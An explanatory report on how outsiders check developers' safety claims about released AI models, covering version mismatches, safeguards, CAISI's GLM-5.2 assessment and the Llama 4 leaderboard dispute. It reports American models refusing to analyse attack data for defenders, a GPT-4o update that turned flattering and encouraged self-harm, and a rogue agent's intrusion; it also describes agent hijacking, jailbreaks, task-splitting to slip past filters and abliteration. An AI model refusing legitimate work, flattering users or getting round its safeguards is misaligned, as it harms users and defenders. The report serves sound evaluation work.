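# How outsiders can verify safety claims about released AI models

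## What it means to check a safety claim about a released model

A safety claim is a developer's statement that an AI model refuses harmful requests, resists attacks or lacks some dangerous ability. Developers usually publish these claims in a model card or system card when they release or update a model, and they tend to run most of the tests themselves. Regulators and companies that deploy the model then have to decide whether to believe the results. Checking a claim from outside means finding out whether it is true of the model that people actually use.

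A company building a chatbot for a chain of pharmacies might download a language model whose documentation lists a harmful-response rate of 2%, meaning that the model gave harmful answers to 2% of the harmful requests in the developer's test. The download is a file of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. This is an open-weight model because anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Each saved version of the weights is a checkpoint. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and any further training or small repair after release creates a new one, sometimes under the same product name.

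The company can compute a hash of its file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash the developer published. A match shows that the download is intact, but not that the developer ran the safety test on that file. The hashes no longer match once the company quantizes the model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Quantization can change behaviour, so the 2% figure applies to a slightly different model from the one on the company's servers.

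A reported rate of harmful answers depends on the model's settings, the number of requests and the accuracy of the labelling. Suppose the developer sent 1,000 harmful requests. A language model can choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Above zero, its answers vary from run to run unless the tester fixes the seed, the number that starts the random process. Reading 1,000 answers by hand is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that labels each answer harmful or harmless. Suppose the judge labelled 20 answers harmful, a rate of 2%. Even if it made no mistakes, that result is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%, at the usual 95% confidence. With 2 harmful answers out of 100, the range would be roughly 0.6% to 7%. If the judge missed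 four in every ten harmful answers, a true rate of 3.3% would also be measured as 2%.

The company also needs to know which safeguards were in place when the developer tested the model. A model-level safeguard is safe behaviour trained into the weights, such as refusing to explain how to make a poison. A system-level safeguard is protection around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs, and is not part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch the filter off. If the developer measured 2% with a filter running, the pharmacy chatbot may do much worse without one.

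### Four questions behind one number

Checking a safety claim includes asking whether the released checkpoint is the one that was tested. A developer may test one version and ship another without intending to mislead, because work on the model continues until release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change so much during a month of outside testing that the results no longer apply to the version deployed. This question arises in the US government's test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and is central to the dispute over Meta's Llama 4. Attestable Audits is a scheme that uses secure hardware to try to prove that the tested and released versions match.

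Another tester who runs the same requests on the same checkpoint should get about the same score as the developer. That requires the developer to disclose the temperature, the seed and the judge, including the wording of the judge's instructions. Two experiments measured how much these choices matter. In one, researchers scored answers to HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with twelve different judge prompts. In the other, they ran the same harmful requests under twenty sampling settings.

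A reproducible score can still be a poor measure of harm outside the test. If the training data contained test items or close copies, a problem called contamination, a model may refuse the exact wording it has seen but answer a paraphrase. Tests of safety filters on new prompts address this. The score also depends on someone's judgment of what counts as harm. On one set of harmful requests, the new model in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored almost two percentage points worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The *System Card* attributes much of the gap to questions about illegal drugs. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such answers for their procedural detail, but they often discouraged drug use, and a different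 grader, such as a pharmacy chain, might well score them differently.

Finally, checking a claim includes finding out whether it still holds after the model is changed. Developers sometimes test again after an update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, is a new safety report for an October update of two existing models, with new sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and other attacks. Deployers can also change open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even well-meant further training can make a model that was relatively safe at release behave harmfully. PatchBench tests small repairs meant to make a model safer. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the harder problem is changes by people who want to remove the safeguards.

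### What each outsider can see

How well an outsider can answer these questions depends on their access. This access is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but usage varies. Charnock and colleagues define black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and white-box access opens the internals fully. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, system prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it deploys another developer's model, with no view of the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code and internal documents. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" could therefore mean different things,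 so it is safer to state what the auditor saw.

| Outsider | Online interface | Weights | Training records | Developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of an open-weight model | Runs its own copy | Yes | Only what the developer publishes | Rarely |
| Deployer of a closed model | Yes, plus its own logs | No | Only what the developer publishes | As a customer |
| Outside researcher | Yes, within public usage limits | Only for open-weight models | Only what the developer publishes | Rarely |
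| Regulator | Yes | If the developer cooperates or the law compels it | If the developer cooperates or the law compels it | If the developer cooperates or the law compels it |
| Contracted auditor | Yes, sometimes before release and with filters off | If the contract allows | If the contract allows | If the contract allows |

The pharmacy company has the full weights, which few contracted auditors of closed models get, so it can rerun the safety test at any temperature and with any judge. But it cannot search the training data for the test questions or ask an engineer which checkpoint produced the 2% figure.

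Checking a claim is harder for a researcher with only an online interface, because filters may hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep the sample too small to support a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues add that sampling cannot cover all possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). A little more access helps a lot. A tester who can read the model's word probabilities can estimate directly how likely an answer is, instead of asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Sharing those probabilities is a risk for the developer, since they can also reveal details of the model's design. Repeating a test later requires what Charnock and colleagues call stable access, meaning the developer keeps the same version available after newer ones have replaced it.

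An outside regulator often starts with no more access to a model than an outside researcher has. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a regulator investigating after an incident typically sees only the model's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and needs the developer's cooperation to see anything more.

Contracted auditors can see more than other outsiders, but the developer largely decides how much they see and for how long. In 2025 two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a longer schedule that still fell short of 20 business days. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2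 Astra on 26 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It therefore had one week with the versions closest to the product. Auditors can get even less access to a developer's internal findings. Charnock and colleagues note that in one evaluation the independent evaluator METR had only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The problem of assurance levels is how much confidence an auditor can offer with a given amount of access, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report illustrates it.

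Charnock and colleagues propose giving auditors more access when a release changes the model more. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a step change in ability would call for white-box access and comprehensive information. This is a sensible way to ration auditors' time, but somebody must decide beforehand that an update is minor, and an outsider without deeper access has to take the developer's word for it.

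### Why results with and without safeguards both matter

A harmful-response rate depends on both what the model is able to do and how well its safeguards stop it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report on the two separately. Testing a "pre-mitigation" model, which the paper defines as one that refuses nothing, estimates what attackers could do if they got past every safeguard or stole the weights. Testing a "post-mitigation" model, which has its refusal training and filters in place, estimates what people can get out of the product. Some developers train for skill and refusal at the same time, so they never have a model without safeguards and must build a "helpful-only" version for the test.

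The two results combine in four ways. A model that has no dangerous ability and refuses reliably is probably fit for any kind of release, including open weights. A model that lacks the ability but refuses poorly may still be safe to deploy, though the developer should fix the safeguards before building something more capable. A model that has a dangerous ability but refuses reliably may be acceptable to offer through an online interface if the developer keeps the weights secure. A model that has a dangerous ability and refuses poorly should not be deployed until its safeguards improve. A low rate of harmful responses is therefore not enough to justify releasing a model's weights, because a dangerous model with good safeguards can also have a low rate.

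Bowen and colleagues tested four models of the time this way. They had no versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the models almost never refused. To measure refusal, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. An LLM judge scored the answers. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%. Whether any of these models counts as safe depends on the cut-offs. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version for general readers, uses 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and calls both arbitrary. With only 39 requests, a measured compliance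 rate of half is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%, and a chemistry quiz is a loose proxy for the ability to make a weapon. The contrast between o1 and GPT-4o is large enough to hold despite these limitations.

One reasonable objection to asking for both kinds of evidence is that a model shown to lack a dangerous ability already seems safe, so testing its refusals as well is wasted effort. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal results show whether the same safeguards would hold on a more capable successor. That is a good reason for a developer or a government to want them, but a weaker one for a deployer, who has to decide about the present model. Both kinds of result give only a lower bound on the danger, because testers may fail to bring out an ability the model has or miss a jailbreak that attackers later find.

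Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025 and found that few developers reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1 and gave figures. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but it did not define the term and gave no results with safeguards on. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on, and said that refusals had increased but not by how much. Meta's public account of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1 consisted of one sentence, which said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". DeepSeek's documentation for its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on.

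That survey is now out of date, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. In the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against a stripped-down part of the Firefox browser. Separate sections cover how well Fable 5.1's filters catch harmful requests and how well they withstand attack. One outside team sent more than 6,500 requests and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the team did get one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and leaving the critical steps to a weaker model, though Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about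 as well unaided. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers capabilities and safeguards in separate sections.

Outside evaluators now also get versions with safeguards off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, states that the institute disabled the cyber safeguards, so its results do not reflect public deployment. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations, which it says share one underlying checkpoint. One task asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Every version with production safeguards refused all the requests. With the system-level filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of them, where earlier models had refused everything. A tester who saw only the production version would have reported that the model refused every request and missed that this depended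 almost entirely on the filters. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

Dividing results into "before" and "after" mitigation is too coarse for someone who wants to rely on them, because the configuration can change the result even when the weights stay the same. On Anthropic's single-message test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers 5.33% of the time through the developer interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model), and 0.47% of the time with the system prompt Anthropic uses on its own consumer site. Neither figure includes the effect of the extra filters that run in production.

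The pharmacy company should therefore ask which of these set-ups produced its 2% figure. It most needs the figure for the bare weights, since those are all it has downloaded. If that figure turns out to be wrong, the company has less recourse than a customer of a closed model. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected checkpoint but, as Casper and colleagues note, has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

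## The US government's test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and claimed that it wrote code about as well as Anthropic's leading public models. The company published no results on whether the model refused harmful requests or resisted attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, tested the model's abilities and safety. CAISI (2026) completed the work on 8 July and released it on 17 July. Because the model's weights were public, CAISI did not need a contract with Z.ai or the company's permission.

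CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It reports mixed results on safeguards and security.

### Reproducing a known score

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. Other deployers download the weights there too, so CAISI almost certainly tested the released model. However, it did not publish a hash of its files, and a developer can replace the files in an online repository.

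The servers ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, a quantized form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. CAISI chose this form because it inferred from a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, that Z.ai served the model to users in FP8. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for temperature, system prompt, length of reasoning and the other settings.

If an outsider measures a lower score than the developer published, either the developer exaggerated or the outsider set the model up badly. To rule out a bad set-up, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. One was for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other was for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2*, a copy of the developer's model card, lists 91.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 99.2% on AIME. CAISI measured 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond. It reports that it also reproduced the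 AIME result, but its table of scores does not include its AIME score.

This check takes little work and catches serious mistakes, which are easy to make. CAISI noted that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the agency's three mathematics benchmarks without a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. A tester who had missed that prompt might have wrongly accused Z.ai of inflating its results.

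The GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of 2 points (a 95% range of about 87.5% to 95.3%), so quantization could still have lowered it by two or three points without anyone noticing. Results on short science questions are also weak evidence that the set-up suits a coding job of several hundred steps, and even weaker evidence that it suits tests of refusals. Z.ai had published no safety scores, so CAISI had nothing to check the safety half of its set-up against.

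### The coding claim

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models used similar amounts of text. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites the company's own scores of 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro and 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, two public coding benchmarks. CAISI did not rerun either benchmark and instead tested the claim with two others, one public and one private.

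The public benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, has the model fix 489 real problems from 12 widely used code repositories. In PortBench, CAISI's own benchmark, the model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The table shows CAISI's scores in per cent, with standard errors.

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
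|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 11.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 19 points on PortBench. If the errors are independent, the 95% ranges for the two gaps are about 7 to 17 points and 7 to 31 points. Both exclude zero, so GLM-5.2 was behind on these tasks. Opus 4.7 is not in the table, but the older Opus 4.6 scored 60% on PortBench in CAISI's spring test, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than that. Z.ai's comparison with the Opus models therefore does not hold on PortBench. CAISI agrees that Z.ai's other claim, that GLM-5.2 is the strongest open model for coding, was probably true if coding includes cyber tasks, although the two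 software benchmarks alone do not show whether it is better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The SWE-Bench problems and their solutions are on the public internet, so a developer could train a model on them. A private test guards against this contamination because Z.ai could not have trained on tasks that CAISI kept to itself. CAISI has less control when it tests closed models. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so the text of the PortBench tasks went to other companies' computers.

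A true gap of 12 points would fit both results within their error bars, so the wider gap on PortBench does not prove that Z.ai's model had seen the public answers. The two benchmarks must also partly measure different skills, because among the American models, Opus 4.8 drops 26 points between the public test and the private one while GPT-5.5 drops only 3. Comparing many benchmarks gives better evidence. *How far behind are open models* compares 8 private and 9 public benchmarks and finds open models 8–10 months behind the best closed models on the private ones, but only 4–6 months behind on the public ones. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so would private tests that happen to require skills in which closed models lead.

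CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models, then scaled them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. Such an increase would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%.

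The formula ranks the models in the same order on every task, but Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and loses to it on PortBench. A single figure for how far one model trails another therefore depends on which benchmarks are used to fit the formula.

### Safety tests without a safety claim

CAISI notes that Z.ai had reported no results for cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI therefore had no safety claims to verify and was producing the first results itself. A deployer who read only Z.ai's documentation would have found scores for competition mathematics but no measurements of what the model refused.

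CAISI began with agent hijacking, which it describes as an attacker planting instructions in material that an agent reads, to push it into harmful actions such as leaking its user's data. Its private benchmark, HijackEval, puts the model in a simulated office. Attackers try to get the model to perform four malicious tasks, and can plant instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document.

CAISI collected 31 public attacks. For each model, task and hiding place, it picked the attack that worked best on a set of practice scenarios, then measured that attack on new scenarios. A real attacker would also choose the best available attack, and using new scenarios keeps a lucky practice result from inflating the score. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, which is a good result against known attacks, though a developer can train a model to ignore them.

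The harder test used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. CAISI ran the search five times and tracked how the best attack improved as the software tried more of them. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so it offers limited support for CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 is "probably" harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

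To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as building attack software or avoiding defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of the requests, and its answers tended to contain less relevant detail than without it. LLM judges decided whether each answer fully complied, and a separate measure counted its relevant keywords. With 30 requests, changing one label moves the result by more than three percentage points.

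GLM-5.2 did worse on a private set of sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI does not state how many questions the set contains. It scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one.

GLM-5.2 never refused during ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 turned down most requests with a stated criminal purpose, but it would work through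 an entire attack when no such purpose was stated.

Whether that is a failing depends partly on who is asking, because defenders build exploits too. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion by an AI agent. *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that leading American models declined to analyse the attack data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the problem it describes is real. CAISI's count of messages before a refusal favours models that refuse sooner, even when the refusal blocks legitimate work.

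### Filters on one side only

In the safety tests, CAISI ran Opus and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with their developers' system-level filters on. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 or the other Chinese models, reasoning that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would have none by default.

This comparison is fair for a deployer choosing between downloading a model and subscribing to one. The pharmacy company from the previous section would get Anthropic's filters along with Anthropic's model, but if it chose GLM-5.2, it would have to find, pay for and maintain its own filters. Nobody can normally buy the American models without filters, so testing them that way would not show what a deployer would get.

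The comparison is much less fair as a judgment of how carefully Z.ai trained its model. The gap on biology questions could come from the training, the filters or both, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra showed that filters can account for nearly all of a model's refusals. A sensible deployer would also add a filter to an open model. CAISI also did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may have protections that the weights alone lack. CAISI warns that tests of that service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

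CAISI already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level filters switched off, which it used for the capability tests. Giving those versions the biology questions and the 30 cyber requests would have shown how much of the American models' advantage came from training. Testing an American open-weight model would also have helped, but the American models that CAISI lists for the safety tests, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, are all closed.

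CAISI tested only the weights as Z.ai released them, a limit that works in GLM-5.2's favour. People can edit open weights to remove a model's refusals, a procedure known as abliteration, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. A good score against jailbreaks is little evidence of safety against an attacker who has the weights, because that attacker can remove the refusals instead of using a jailbreak.

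Z.ai said more about the safety of its next model, GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of weights and citing safety.

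### DeepSeek before, Kimi K3 after

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, was much harsher. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CAISI, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Differences that large do not depend on small details of method. CAISI did not report the GLM-5.2 results on the same scale, but it also tested DeepSeek V4 and another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, and GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than both.

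CAISI has also changed what its reports cover. The DeepSeek report covered price and how often models repeated Chinese government narratives. In December 2025, CAISI published capability scores and a censorship test for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, but no jailbreak or hijacking results. The GLM-5.2 report includes jailbreak and hijacking results but leaves out censorship. A deployer comparing Chinese models on one safety measure over time will therefore find gaps.

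The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 was faster and narrower. CAISI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and published a week after the model's launch, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber tasks and explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the choice of tests. Publishing early had a clear advantage because governments and companies learned something about the model while Moonshot could still have held back the weights.

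Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76.2% and notes that the agencies did not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the comparison. Kimi K3 also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. Like GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 did not refuse to build exploits.

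The joint assessment also scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither document explains the difference. It is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models, but it shows that even the same office may get different scores for the same open-weight model on the same public benchmark.

### Criticism of CAISI's methods and neutrality

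The most specific criticism of CAISI's methods concerns its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used several of the benchmarks that later appeared in the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, reply that three benchmarks account for the large gap. The first is PortBench, which outsiders cannot inspect. The second is a set of hacking puzzles, for which CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest statistically. The third is a test of abstract reasoning, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines benchmarks in its own index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

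Brand and Lambert also object to the simple program CAISI gives models for coding tasks. Programmers use richer tools such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in them, so a plain set-up may understate what a model can do. This objection also applies to the GLM-5.2 test, which used the same kind of plain agent. But it is not evidence that the set-up hurt Chinese models more than American ones. They also disagree about the true gap, since Brand thinks open models are close behind closed ones and Lambert thinks they are further behind.

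In its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and gave every model the same kind of agent and the same budgets so that the scores would be comparable. The commitment is a good defence against the charge of picking tests that make Chinese models look bad, but it does not settle whether the chosen tests deserve their weight. By July, CAISI had added ExploitBench and dropped the abstract reasoning test, and it does not repeat the commitment in the GLM-5.2 report.

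Other critics doubt CAISI's motives. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the 2025 report a "political hit piece disguised as science", objects to its secret benchmarks and complains that it left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, though it did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. Hartford makes uncensored models and has a stake in the argument. He also spends much of the essay denying that DeepSeek's weights contain spyware, which CAISI does not allege in its summary. The suspicion of bias still has a basis, because when the report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

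CAISI's official duties also give it a reason to find fault with Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the office's tasks assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The office has a new name because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

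CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does not appear one-sided. It finds that the model strongly resists known hijacking attacks, confirms part of Z.ai's coding claim and states the limits that a defender of the model would raise. Readers can check some of the results because the weights, SWE-Bench Verified and ExploitBench are public. They cannot repeat the hijacking test, the malicious cyber requests or the biology questions, which CAISI keeps private. CAISI has good reasons for secrecy, since developers could train on published questions and some of the biology material may be hazardous, but readers must therefore trust CAISI for most of the safety findings. A second institute, preferably in a country without a stake in the US-China rivalry, could run the private tests on the same weights and publish its own scores without revealing the questions.

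## Llama 4 and the question of which version was tested

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta cited a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The score placed Maverick second on the leaderboard, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released.

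LMArena calculates its ratings from users' votes, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 400-point lead wins ten for every one it loses. A model can therefore climb the leaderboard by writing in a style voters like. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the version that anyone could download from Hugging Face, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

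Meta had disclosed the difference, but only in small print. In The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), a Meta spokesperson calls the experimental model "a chat optimized version we experimented with" and says that Meta tries many custom variants. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison, an independent AI researcher, had been impressed by the ranking and missed the small print. He told The Verge that he couldn't even use the model that got the high score.

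Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied it and blamed the uneven quality that users reported on implementations that still needed work. In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to found a rival company, but his account fits what Meta had already admitted about LMArena.

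Meta had also privately tested many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 27 on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release and 16 more on the image leaderboard. A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits partly from luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts this advantage at only about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and notes that it shrinks as new votes come in. If that estimate is right, luck explains little of the fall from second place to 32nd. Even after new votes correct the score of the version on the site, that score does not apply to a different version.

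LMArena's rules did not clearly forbid what Meta did. According to LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, the site had listed only models that outsiders could download or use online since March 2024. The site, now called Arena, has since added a rule that a developer who launches a model early there must confirm in writing that it is identical to the model the public will get (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated April 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

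This rule is useful, but outsiders have to trust the developer unless somebody compares the two versions. Developers may also choose the system prompt for the test, so a deployer could have the tested weights and still see different behaviour, as with Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

### The same gap in safety tests

The 1417 score measured which answers people preferred, and nobody presented it as evidence of safety. A company that chose Maverick because of the score got a less popular chatbot than it expected. If a developer measured a harmful-response rate on one version and released another, a company using the released version could get a chatbot that gives dangerous answers. Training a model to be more agreeable can also change what it refuses.

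Meta says in its announcement that Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It does not specify whether the Llama 4 figure is for Scout, Maverick or an experimental version. Outsiders can test the public weights with political questions, but the announcement does not include the questions Meta used.

Outside safety testers often test a saved version of a model while the developer continues to work on it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled what eight developers had disclosed about outside tests of a leading model.

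| Model | What the record shows about the version tested |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The UK's AI Security Institute had an early snapshot; Apollo Research had a pre-release snapshot |
| GPT-5 | Testers had early checkpoints, then the final launch candidates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Testers had a preview version labelled 05-06, with filters off |
| Grok 4 | xAI says it released the version used in its final round of safety tests |
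| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai offered a version without refusal training or filters |
| Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-Max | No mention of outside testing |

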